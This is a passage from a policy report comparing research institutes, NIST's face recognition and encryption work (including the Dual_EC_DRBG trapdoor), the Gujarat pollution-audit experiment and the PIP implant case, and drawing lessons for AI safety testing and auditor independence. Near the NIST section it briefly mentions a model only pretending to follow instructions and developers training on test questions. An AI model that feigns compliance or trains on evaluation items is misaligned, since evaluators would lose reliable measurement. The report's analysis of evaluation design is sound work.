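| NIST | 85% | under 5%, as service fees | mostly long-term |

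Intarakumnerd and Goto recommend high staff turnover and funding in equal thirds for institutes that serve today's industry. People in the sector already regard that funding mix as ideal. For institutes that produce public goods such as standards, they recommend direct government funding and fairly permanent jobs, because companies may have little immediate demand for this work. NIST also prefers projects that benefit several industries to those that help a single firm.

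The researchers chose the study's five institutes partly because they were large and internationally recognised, and did not compare them with institutes that had failed. A failed institute might also have had short contracts and industry income, so the study cannot show that these features cause success.

An institute can meet a target for outside income without getting most of the money from industry. In 1985 the Australian government told CSIRO to raise 30% of its budget from outside. This pushed its researchers to approach companies, and a later government review found that CSIRO had met the target, but most of the outside money came from other parts of government. Critics also argued that industry should not set an institute's priorities when taxpayers would still pay 70% of the cost.

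### Britain's version of Fraunhofer

Britain adopted the rule of thirds when it set up its Catapult centres. The idea came from the entrepreneur Hermann Hauser. Lord Mandelson, the business secretary, had asked him to study how other countries turned research into products. Hauser's March 2010 report, *The Current and Future Role of Technology and Innovation Centres*, drew on examples from 12 countries. He concluded that British efforts were too small, followed no national strategy and paid too little attention to what businesses needed, according to New Electronics' *Hauser Report calls for commitment to sustained funding of Innovation Centres*.

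A few weeks later, Hauser's slides *Clerk Maxwell Centres (TICs)* (2010) listed Fraunhofer, ITRI, South Korea's ETRI and the Dutch institute TNO alongside his proposed centres. He suggested naming the centres after the physicist James Clerk Maxwell. They would take technologies from early laboratory work almost to production. The government announced £200 million for the plan in *Government invests £200m in technology centres* and promised each centre a high degree of autonomy. It later chose the name Catapult, which the National Academies' *Catapult* describes as an attempt to build a brand with a reputation like Fraunhofer's.

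New centres typically received a core grant of £10 million a year for five years and then had to apply for renewal. In the long run, the core grant was supposed to provide a third of a centre's income. Another third would come from competitive research grants won jointly with partners, and the rest from commercial work.

These proportions resembled Fraunhofer's, but the incentives differed. A Fraunhofer institute's base funding rises and falls with its industry income, while a Catapult received the same £10 million a year whether or not companies hired it, at least until the five years were up.

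The government wanted the Catapults to get the second third of their funding from competitive grants, but the grant rules made that hard too. In a reply to a House of Lords committee, the business ministry, BEIS, acknowledged that universities and research organisations could receive only 30% of any collaborative grant from Innovate UK, the government agency that funded the Catapults. On a grant of £1 million, a Catapult and its university partners would have to share £300,000.

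### What the reviews measured

Hauser (2014) reviewed the centres at the government's request in *Review of the Catapult network*. He found that customers valued them but that it was too early to show any long-term effect. His first recommendation was that the government keep investing in the existing centres for the long term, as long as they performed well. A witness later told a Lords committee that the review was "a real endorsement", according to a UK Parliament transcript, but Hauser had proposed the centres himself, which weakens the endorsement.

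The next review, Ernst & Young's *Catapult Network Review* (2017), was much harsher. The business ministry commissioned it, and the consultants studied about 275 documents and met about 250 people. They thought the idea behind the Catapults was sound but concluded that the network had probably not delivered the benefits or value for money that the government had expected.

The centres received about £1,250 million between the financial years 2014 and 2017. About 60% came from core grants and other direct public funding, and 40% came from collaborative grants and commercial work, which were meant to provide two thirds. Only the High Value Manufacturing Catapult, a group of seven centres, achieved the planned split of one third each from core grants, collaborative grants and commercial work. Even this result understates its reliance on public money, because Ernst & Young counted only the core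 grant as public, and this Catapult received most of the funding that other public bodies gave the network.

Three centres, for digital technology, transport and cities, missed their original targets for commercial income by a combined £15.3 million, or 66%. Innovate UK and the centres then agreed to cut the targets by about a third, but the centres still fell 48% short of them. Five centres similarly missed their targets for collaborative grants. Ernst & Young also found that Innovate UK's records of its core grant payments differed materially from the centres' own, and that nobody had reconciled the figures before the review.

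These figures measure how well the centres raised money, not whether they helped anyone. Two other consultancies, SQW and Frontier Economics, had tried to estimate the economic impact. Ernst & Young considered their approach reasonable, but thought the data too poor and the centres too young for a firm answer. The consultants' own case studies included some convincing examples of benefit, though they warned that these were open to selection and confirmation bias.

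Ernst & Young recommended that the government withhold further money from the three weakest centres unless they agreed on a detailed plan for the next 12 months. In 2018, the government approved another five years of funding for the network.

BEIS's *Catapult Network Review* (2021) was more favourable, but its headline numbers mostly measure activity. It credits the centres with more than 14,750 collaborations with industry, 2,000 with universities and support for over 8,000 small and medium-sized firms, all figures taken from the network's own promotional brochure. They do not show how many of the firms would have done the same work anyway, or whether a "collaboration" was a year-long project or something much smaller. The ministry also decided in advance not to question the Catapults' purpose or assess them individually.

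The 2021 review did not compare clients with similar firms that had not used a Catapult, so it could not address the selection problem as Comin and colleagues did for Fraunhofer, but it recommended collecting better evidence of impact. The *Catapult Network Review 2023 update* (2023) describes nine Catapults with more than 50 locations, a measure of the network's reach.

### Why some centres did better

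Ernst & Young had the most confidence in two Catapults, High Value Manufacturing and Cell and Gene Therapy. Both had planned their work around economic benefit from the start. Across the rest of the network, the consultants found no agreed statement of what a Catapult was for, and few plans that identified a specific market failure to address. Centres also did better when their chair had relevant business experience.

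Existing demand probably mattered too. A manufacturer can usually tell whether a new production method saves money, and knows which department would pay for it. It is much less obvious who would buy an innovation in "future cities", since the benefits might be spread among councils, transport companies and residents. Ernst & Young suggested that the government open new centres only where there was already a large industry, a recognisable cluster of firms in Britain and evidence of demand.

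BEIS instead emphasised the centres' age, because the oldest had attracted the most private investment and business partners. Age may well help, but the opening dates suggest it cannot be the whole explanation. The Cell and Gene Therapy Catapult opened in October 2012, only eight months before the digital and cities centres that performed so much worse. High Value Manufacturing opened earlier, in October 2011, but it also had the most obvious customers and a large share of the money. The reviews do not separate the effects of these advantages.

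The funding split was a poor measure of performance. The Cell and Gene Therapy Catapult missed its target for collaborative grants and relied heavily on public money, yet Ernst & Young judged it one of the two best centres. This suggests that a government should be wary of closing a centre only because companies provide less than a third of its income.

### What firms would rather not pay for

Taiwanese firms would have welcomed the profits from chipmaking but avoided it because it was risky. Once the state had taken on much of the early risk, UMC and TSMC stood to profit from using the technology. The successful Catapults also offered companies something that could increase their sales or cut their costs. Searching an AI model for dangerous behaviour seldom does either for its developer. Neither the Taiwanese nor the British case shows that an institute can get companies to adopt something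 they would rather not pay for.

Some safety work has paying customers. A company selling an AI system to hospitals may want help making it more reliable, and a centre like a Catapult could provide shared equipment and expertise. But a centre that relied on such customers would tend to work on the faults that buyers notice rather than those that mainly harm other people.

The Taiwanese government's role as an investor would also be hard to copy. Public shareholding helped UMC and TSMC get started, and the state's interest in their success did little harm. A government that owned part of an AI developer while its institute tested the developer's models would have a financial interest in favourable results.

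When it comes to funding, safety testing is closer to the standards work Intarakumnerd and Goto describe at NIST than to ITRI's work for manufacturers. If a government required a safety institute to earn a third of its income from companies, the institute would face the same pressure to find paying clients as a Fraunhofer institute. It might also meet much of the target with money from other parts of government, as CSIRO did.

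## The US standards institute NIST: face recognition tests and encryption standards

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, was founded in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. It mostly produces measurements, test methods and standards for anyone to use, and rarely works for individual clients. Most of its money comes from Congress, so it has far less reason than a Fraunhofer institute to look for customers. During the 2025 government shutdown, NIST stopped updating most of its website but kept updating the parts about programmes with other funding, such as laboratory accreditation, according to a notice on its *Face Technology Evaluations* page.

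NIST sets security standards for the federal government's civilian computer systems. Federal agencies must follow these standards, but NIST is not a regulator and nobody else has to. The government buys so much, however, that the standards have spread through most of the economy, as Leech, Ferris and Scott (2018) explain in *The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996-2017*. NIST's work on face recognition and encryption, which includes one serious failure, began long before its AI testing unit existed.

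### How the face recognition tests work

To have NIST test its software, a developer signs an agreement, adapts the software to an interface that NIST has published, encrypts it and submits it. Taking part is free and open to developers worldwide, as NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* explains for one of the tests. NIST runs the software on its own computers, using photographs that the developers have not seen. Developers who had the photographs could train on them and score well without getting better at recognising new faces. The software arrives in compiled form, so NIST cannot see how it works, which protects the developer's trade secrets. NIST then publishes each algorithm's error rates under the developer's name.

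Some of the tests are one-to-one, where the software checks whether two photographs show the same person. Others are one-to-many, where it searches a database for a match. A search can miss a person who is in the database or return someone who is not the person in the photograph, and developers can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. A detective with a single photograph may be willing to look through 20 candidates, but a licensing office that checks tens of thousands of applicants a day needs software that returns only matches that are likely to be correct.

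In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018) tested 127 search algorithms, mainly on 26.6 million portrait photographs of 12.3 million people. They also repeated a test published in 2014, in which algorithms from October 2013 searched a database of 1.6 million people. The table compares the best algorithm from each year.

| What counts as a miss | October 2013 | June 2018 |
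|---|---|---|
| The right person is not among the top 20 candidates | 2.9% | 0.15% |
| The right person is not ranked first | 4.1% | 0.23% |
| The software does not report the right person when set to give a false alarm in only 1 in 1,000 searches | 9.7% | 1.6% |

NIST's headline was that the best algorithm now missed 20 times fewer people. This is about right for the first two rows, but the improvement is only sixfold in the third, which matters most where no one has time to check a list of candidates. When the database grew to 12 million people, even the best algorithm missed 10.7% at the same false alarm rate. In some scenarios, developers' error rates ranged from a few tenths of a percent to more than 50%.

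### What caused the improvement

Grother and colleagues attribute the gains to deep convolutional neural networks, which learn from many examples what features of an image to use. They also write that NIST's regular evaluations "have fostered improvements". Both may be true, but the timing suggests that the new technology mattered more. Between NIST's 2010 and 2013 tests of search algorithms, the leading developer, NEC, reduced its misses by about 30%, and other active developers reduced theirs by around 10%. The large gains came only after developers replaced their old methods with neural networks.

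The tests probably helped in smaller ways. Much academic research on neural networks used a public benchmark that Grother and colleagues considered too easy, because it only involved deciding whether two photographs matched and tolerated many false matches. NIST gave developers a harder test, closer to what police forces and passport offices need, and sent them technical feedback after each round. By 2018, at least 28 developers had beaten the best algorithm of 2013. A public ranking may have pushed slower developers to catch up, although they could also have learned the new methods from published research. Nobody has estimated how much of this progress the industry would have made without the tests.

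### False matches and who bears them

In December 2019 the same team published *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, which tested whether the accuracy of face recognition varies with age, sex, and race or country of birth. The study covered nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers and used more than 18 million images, according to a NIST bulletin. NIST announced that most of the algorithms matched faces from some groups more accurately than faces from others.

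False matches in one-to-many searches were the most worrying result because they can lead the police to accuse the wrong person. NIST found that these errors were more common for African American women (Price, 2019, *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*). It ran this part of the test on a single FBI database of 1.6 million mugshots, so the size of the difference may not be the same in other collections. But some developers supplied very accurate search algorithms that showed no detectable difference in false matches, according to a summary reposted by Explore AI Ethics (2019).

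This work is closer to AI safety than the accuracy rankings, because the person who suffers from a false match is usually not the customer. A police force may hardly notice that its software makes more mistakes about one group, and the developer has little reason to point it out. NIST could measure the difference because it had the photographs and the software, and had no product of its own to sell. The result also undermined any claim by developers that unequal error rates were unavoidable in accurate software.

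### Whether buyers used the scores

The 2018 results gave buyers good reason to upgrade their systems or look for a new supplier. Route Fifty's *Facial recognition shows big improvements* (2018) quotes advice that organisations should consider doing so, because replacing an algorithm could by itself make a system much more accurate. It is harder to establish how many did. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* argues that the best-known US government systems already used some of the top-performing suppliers. However, the association represents companies that sell such products, and an agency could have chosen a good supplier for reasons other than its test results. It is even less clear how far regulators have relied on the scores.

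Developers advertise their NIST results, evidently because they think buyers consider them. In August 2026 the French company Idemia advertised that it had come first in most of the latest one-to-many tests, as SecurityWorldMarket's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results* (2026) reports. It also said it had reduced its errors in the visa test by more than 40% since its 2025 entry, according to ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026).

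The product a buyer is offered may differ from the software that NIST tested. NIST's participation terms do not require a submission to be commercially available or in use anywhere. Good results on police portraits are also weak evidence of how well the same algorithm will work with a badly placed camera.

NIST still runs the programme, but has renamed it and split it into one part for recognising people and another for analysing images. It has kept the procedures for taking part. New developers were still joining the one-to-one test in March 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. NIST also published a second demographic report in 2022, and its *FRTE Demographics* page has a table of results by age, sex and race.

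### The open competition for AES

Many people distrusted NIST's first encryption standard, the Data Encryption Standard (DES) of 1977, from the start. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and also protects American ones, had pressed for a shorter key and made unexplained changes to the design, and they suspected that it had built in a secret weakness. Cryptographers later worked out that the changes protected DES against a kind of attack that was not publicly known at the time. But the shorter key did weaken DES, and by 1999 a network of almost 100,000 personal computers could find a key in less than a day.

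NIST held an open competition to choose the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the replacement for its Data Encryption Standard. In September 1997 it invited anyone in the world to propose an encryption method, on condition that the winner would be free for everyone to use. It received 21 entries, 15 of which met its minimum requirements. The designers presented their methods at a conference in California in 1998, where other cryptographers criticised the designs. NIST held a second conference in Rome in 1999, narrowed the field to five, and then took public comments for another nine months while its staff continued testing.

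In October 2000 NIST chose the cipher Rijndael, by the Belgian researchers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. NIST rated the security margin of three other finalists "high" and Rijndael's only "adequate", but Rijndael was fast, used little memory and had a simple structure that made it easier to defend. NIST published this reasoning, so experts who disagreed with the trade-off could see exactly how NIST had made it.

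The NSA also took part in the evaluation and, by one estimate, contributed 13 person-years of analysis. Its involvement did not damage confidence in AES as it had in DES, because many researchers outside the US government were trying to break the same designs and nobody had to rely on the agency's judgment.

AES became the federal standard in 2001, and European and Japanese authorities also recommended it. But companies were slow to switch. In the survey by Leech and colleagues, private organisations first used AES in their data centres in 2010 on average, and their last data centres adopted it in 2014. Researchers had already found serious weaknesses in the old standard, but replacing it was expensive and few users felt any urgency.

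### Estimating what AES was worth

Leech and colleagues estimated that AES had been worth $250 billion to the American economy by 2017, or $1,976 for every dollar NIST had spent. NIST commissioned the study, according to CyberScoop's *NIST estimates $250 billion economic impact from its encryption standard*. In a NIST press release, the institute's director at the time called the result an "outstanding return on investment".

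The researchers first supposed that, without the competition, the market would have been split between several incompatible encryption methods from about 1997 to 2005, and that something like Camellia, a Japanese method published in 2000, would eventually have become common. They then asked encryption companies and users what this would have cost them in slower processing, extra testing, security breaches and lost sales.

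The researchers received 169 replies, but only 74 contained enough figures for a direct estimate. The benefits for these 74 alone came to $29 for every dollar NIST spent. They used a statistical model to predict the benefits of the other 95 from their industry and type of organisation. They then scaled up the totals to cover seven sectors of the economy, based on the share of each sector's workers that the respondents employed.

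This last step produced most of the $250 billion. The 13 respondents in health care employed about 0.45% of the sector's workforce, so the researchers multiplied their estimated benefits of $555 million by about 224 to reach $124 billion, half of the national total. The respondent counts for the seven sectors add up to 216, although only 169 people replied. Some people must therefore have been counted in more than one sector, with their full benefits included each time.

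The ratio of 29 to 1 is more credible because it compares everything NIST spent with the benefits to a small group of users, and because the researchers assumed that each organisation would have had to deal with only one extra encryption method. It still relies on respondents' guesses about a world without AES, and those respondents chose to answer a survey that came with a covering note from a senior NIST official. It is reasonable to conclude that the competition was worth far more than the roughly $2.6 million a year it cost NIST, but no particular figure deserves much weight.

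AES probably did more to get people to agree on one kind of strong encryption than to make strong encryption available. Several alternatives already existed in the mid-1990s, and some people in the industry told the researchers that one of these would have come into wide use without AES. But about 71% of those who answered a question about this thought the market would have fragmented.

### Dual_EC_DRBG and the National Security Agency

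While AES was spreading, NIST was preparing a standard for generating random numbers, which encryption software needs to create keys. The software usually gets them from a pseudorandom generator, which turns a short secret into a long stream of bits that look unpredictable. Anyone who can predict the stream can work out the keys, however strong the encryption.

NIST's 2006 standard offered four random number generators. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. It uses an elliptic curve, a set of points that can be added together by a special rule. Multiplying a point by a number means adding the point to itself that many times. This is easy to do, but working backwards from the result to the number is practically impossible. The standard specified two points, P and Q. At each step the generator has a secret number *s*. It uses *sQ* to produce its output and *sP* to produce the next secret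 number.

If someone chose P and Q at random, this would be safe as far as anyone knows. But a person who chose them deliberately could pick a number *d* and set P equal to *dQ*, which makes *sP* equal to *d* times *sQ*. That person could reconstruct *sQ* from a piece of the output, multiply it by *d* to get the generator's next secret number, and then predict everything it produced from then on. Cryptographers call this a trapdoor. The generator removed only about 16 bits from its output at each step, so an attacker could fill them in by trying around 65,000 possibilities.

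The NSA supplied the P and Q that the standard recommended. Researchers pointed out the possibility of a trapdoor in 2005, before NIST published the standard. In 2006 others showed that the output was not quite random, which alone should have disqualified the generator. NIST could have corrected this by removing more bits, which would also have made the trapdoor impractical to use. The NSA said the correction was unnecessary, and NIST accepted this. In 2007 the security writer Bruce Schneier drew attention to the possible trapdoor in *Wired*. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret number and no plans to withdraw the generator.

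In September 2013, press reports based on documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden claimed that the NSA had used its influence over NIST to insert the trapdoor in the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG (Computerworld, *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find*). The documents described a programme to put weaknesses into commercial encryption and influence technical standards. Within days NIST advised people to stop using the generator, and in 2014 it removed it from the standard.

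By then, more than 50 products containing Dual_EC_DRBG had passed NIST's validation programme, though some may not have used it. Accredited laboratories in the programme check whether encryption products follow NIST's standards. The standard allowed companies to generate their own P and Q, but a product containing Dual_EC_DRBG had to include the NSA's P and Q to pass. The laboratories could therefore apply the standard correctly and still certify a product with a trapdoor.

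### How NIST came to defer

NIST's director asked an outside advisory board, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to investigate, and it recruited seven experts, including the cryptographer Ron Rivest and the internet pioneer Vint Cerf. The committee published their findings in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014). One of the seven, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten, concluded that the generator very probably contained an NSA trapdoor. He thought NIST had acted in good faith but had "failed to exercise independent judgment".

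The main reason was that NIST had no specialist in elliptic curves at the time, while the NSA had many more people who understood them. NIST's staff were short of time and concentrated on the generators they had designed themselves. The standard also grew out of work by X9, a private standards committee whose members often accept a colleague's proposal if it seems harmless. By the time NIST had to decide for itself, the Defense Department was already using the generator, which became another argument for leaving it alone.

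In this case, another part of government, the NSA, captured NIST. It could do so without funding NIST's work, because it had knowledge that NIST lacked and because federal law requires NIST to consult it. Under a 1989 agreement, the two agencies also had to review security techniques together before NIST could publish them. Either agency could refer a disagreement to cabinet level, and no action could be taken until it was settled. Felten thought this might have amounted to a veto. A 2010 version of the agreement dropped the referral procedure but kept the joint review.

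The NSA had improved DES in one respect and later corrected a flaw in another NIST standard, so consulting it is not a mistake in itself. NIST's error was to rely on an agency with an interest in weak encryption for advice that NIST could not check. A NIST employee told the reviewers that the institute had asked whether it believed the method had a trapdoor, when it should have asked whether to approve a method that could have one.

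The evidence about NIST's conduct is unusually good, because its staff were open with the reviewers about their mistakes. The NSA's conduct is less certain, because nobody from the agency attended the main meeting and it was still vetting its correspondence with NIST when the experts wrote their assessments. Another of the seven, Steven Lipner of Microsoft, noted that as far as he knew, the Snowden allegations remained unconfirmed.

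Doubts about the generator spread to other NIST standards, including 15 elliptic curves for digital signatures that the NSA had helped to produce. No one had found a weakness in the curves, but nobody could rule one out, and Felten recommended that NIST generate new ones in public. Outside the federal government, use of these standards is mostly voluntary, so even unfounded doubts can reduce it.

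### NIST's reforms

In February 2014 NIST published a draft description of how it develops encryption standards, its first attempt to write the process down. It also began to require that each standard acknowledge any contribution from the NSA. Previously it had sometimes left out the names of individual NSA authors, partly because the NSA took too long to approve their release. Some of the NSA's comments on drafts had also never become public.

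The Visiting Committee recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, use open competitions where it could, and bring in outside experts where its own staff lacked expertise. The committee wrote that NIST should still be able to ask for the NSA's advice but must be able to reject it. NIST (2015) reported that it had changed its investments and processes after considering the committee's advice and public comments. NIST had already hired a specialist in elliptic curves by the time of the review.

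These changes make a repeat less likely, but they do not remove the original conflict. The law still requires NIST to consult the NSA, and the NSA still has both of its missions. The reforms also depend on funding from Congress. If NIST lost its specialists in a budget cut, it could easily become dependent on the NSA again, even if its written procedures stayed the same.

### Conditions for a trustworthy test

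Open participation alone did not protect NIST from the NSA. Outside cryptographers took part in the work on Dual_EC_DRBG and found the trapdoor problem eight years before the Snowden documents were published, but they could not make NIST act. In the AES competition, by contrast, criticism could eliminate a candidate, and NIST had to explain its choice to people who had spent years studying the alternatives. A public comment period for an AI safety standard would achieve little if the institute did not understand the comments or could ignore them without giving reasons.

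Hidden test data suits face recognition better than encryption. An encryption method should be safe even if everyone knows its design, so the AES candidates benefited from complete openness. Face recognition software learns from examples, so it could learn the test itself if the data were public, and so could a language model. But outsiders cannot repeat NIST's measurements on the same photographs. They have to trust NIST, although the published procedure and the large number of competing developers make it more likely that someone would notice a serious mistake.

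Naming the developers in NIST's face recognition tests gave the good ones a reason to take part, because they could advertise their scores. Naming might work less well in tests for dangerous behaviour in AI models, because a developer that expects an embarrassing result can stay away. Even in face recognition, some companies that claimed to have the technology did not enter.

The procedure would also be difficult to copy for frontier models. Face recognition developers send NIST a compiled program, which it runs on its own machines. A frontier developer may refuse to let its model leave its own servers. The institute would then have to send its test questions to those servers, where the developer could record them and use them in training. NIST also nearly always knew the right answer in the face tests, because its records showed who was in each photograph. No such record exists for many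 of the behaviours that worry AI safety researchers, such as a model only pretending to follow instructions.

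## Who pays the tester: an audit experiment in Gujarat and a breast implant scandal

NIST, which gets most of its funding from Congress, tests face recognition software free of charge. Usually, though, the company that needs an audit or a certificate chooses the auditor, pays the fee and receives the report. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that in every audit market they knew of, the audited company hired its own auditor.

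This gives the auditor a motive to please the client. If it reports a fault, the client can go elsewhere next year, while a reputation for leniency attracts other clients with something to hide. Price competition adds to the pressure, because a client that only wants a pass has no reason to pay for careful measurement, and an auditor that skips the work can undercut one that does it. But a lenient auditor risks losing its licence, being sued, or losing the trust of the people who rely on its reports.

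Some evidence of this comes from credit ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. But the two agencies may have differed in other ways. An experiment can deal with that problem, and the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat agreed to take part in one.

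### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visited the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. As safeguards, auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

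The plants still chose and paid the auditors, and everyone involved told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. A plant typically paid about 24,000 rupees ($480 at the time) for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 plants that needed a private audit in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers first drew up a list of 633 plants and put a random half of them under a new system. They then removed plants that turned out not to need an audit, using the same criteria for both halves, which left 233 plants under the new system and 240 under the old one. The new system ran for two years, 2009 and 2010, and had four parts:

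- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool of research money.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, as judged by the repeat measurements. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

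Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some plants under the old system, although these results did not affect anyone's pay. This let the researchers compare the auditors' figures with a second team's in both groups.

### What the auditors reported

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. The repeat measurements showed that 59% of plants exceeded it. The auditors tended to report figures slightly below the limit rather than very low ones, which were more likely to attract attention. The table gives the share of particulate readings that fell between 75% and 100% of the limit.

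| System | Auditors' reports | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, as the second row of the table shows.

Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new system, so the improvement did not come only from honest firms replacing dishonest ones. When the researchers compared these firms' figures with the repeat measurements, they found a difference in the same direction, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

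Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, the researchers had emissions measured at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new system's group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary), and most of the fall was in water pollution. Part of this difference comes from a few very dirty plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings cuts it to 0.11, though the researchers give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

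The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. These plants were the most likely to be punished if an auditor reported their pollution honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities more than 70% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when a plant was only slightly over.

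### Why the parts cannot be separated

Every plant under the new system got random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements and accuracy pay together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could take the higher fee and still accept money from the plant for a good report. If plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor hoping to be hired again would still benefit from being lenient. If auditors were assigned but paid the old price, they could not afford to do the work.

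The evidence on accuracy pay is weaker. Reported pollution under the new system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when this pay began, but something else could have changed at the same time. Higher fees alone are an unlikely explanation, because the new system paid about 21,000 rupees more per audit, while the researchers estimated that actually taking the measurements cost an extra 26,000. On average, an auditor that had previously skipped the work would have made less money by starting to do it.

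The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, though the benefit estimate rests mostly on uncertain assumptions about the harm from pollution. They also warned that the effects might fade after two years if the engineering colleges began colluding with the auditors. Around three in ten plants submitted no audit in a typical year under either system. Within those limits, the experiment is strong evidence that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make them report more honestly.

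### Breast implants certified by TÜV Rheinland

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) commissioned the German testing company TÜV Rheinland to certify its breast implants, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2017). TÜV Rheinland was a "notified body", a certifier that an EU government has authorised to check that products meet EU requirements. In 2010 the French authorities found that PIP had been using industrial silicone in them. By then more than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received the implants, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015).

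TÜV Rheinland had checked PIP's quality system and the documents describing the implant's design, which specified an approved silicone. It visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, but did not examine its business records or have any finished implants tested. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) recounts the case of a patient who received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed. After PIP became insolvent, Schmitt sued the certifier, arguing that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud.

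Courts in Germany and France disagreed about whether the certifier was to blame. In 2013 a court in Frankenthal found that TÜV Rheinland had not breached its duty of care, and an appeal court agreed, according to the law firm CMS (2017). The same year, a commercial court in Toulon found the certifier liable to French victims whether or not PIP had deceived it, as the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports. A French appeal court ruled for TÜV Rheinland in July 2015 in a case brought by six distributors and 1,700 women. France's highest court overturned that decision in 2018, and in 2021 an appeal court in Paris again found the certifier negligent.

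In February 2017, the Court of Justice confirmed to the German courts that a notified body's role is to protect the people who use the devices, but left national law to decide whether they could claim damages (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*). It also held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but had to investigate if there was evidence that a device might not comply. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim a few months later.

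The EU was already rewriting its rules on medical devices, and the case heavily influenced the changes, according to *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017). Under the 2017 regulation, certifiers must make a surprise visit to a manufacturer at least once every five years and test samples of its products. National authorities and the European Commission also supervise certifiers more closely. But the manufacturer still chooses and pays the certifier, so the certifier still has a motive to please it.

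The PIP case is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment about how payment affects testing. It is a single case of deliberate fraud, and a government-funded certifier could also have missed it if it had visited only by appointment and read only the design documents. The case is better evidence about the scope of certification, because TÜV Rheinland had certified a quality system and a design on paper, while patients needed to know what was in the implant.

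### The outside auditors promised to the White House

The six AI companies committed to hiring outside auditors by 31 December 2026 in a voluntary two-page accord signed in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers that each company should have: internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee to receive the reports and see that problems are fixed.

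Each developer will select, and presumably pay, its own auditor, which reports to a committee of the developer's board. The accord, as Mascellino describes it, does not require anyone to publish the findings, so whether the auditor may publish them will probably depend on its contract. President Trump said that AI companies should police themselves.

In these respects the accord is weaker than Gujarat's old system, in which every audit at least went to a regulator that could close the plant. The timetable is also odd, because the companies are due to hire auditors a month before the deadline for their minimum internal standards for safety controls. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

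The lack of rules worries some auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. In one of her examples, an evaluator accepts a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. This is much like what happened with PIP. She also warns about firms that assess controls they helped to design.

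*I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by another technology auditor, argues that rules would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. The price of an audit in Gujarat suggests this concern is realistic. Both writers have an interest in strict entry rules, which would also protect established firms from new competitors. Desai's company sells AI assurance, meaning assessments of whether an AI system is safe and works as claimed.

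### Other ways to choose and pay evaluators

Desai proposes minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial ties, transparent methods and independent review of their work. She also welcomes a new service from the American accountants' body AICPA and the AI certification company AIUC. It combines a standard audit of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter. These measures would make a poor audit easier to recognise. But the developer would still choose the auditor, and Gujarat's experience shows that qualifications and the threat of losing a licence may not be enough.

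A second approach is to license the verifiers. Under California's Senate Bill 813, introduced in 2025, the state's attorney general would approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certification would give a developer some protection in lawsuits. The attorney general could withdraw approval from a body that did its job badly. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar system of supervised private auditors. Several bills in Congress would create a federal AI regulator.

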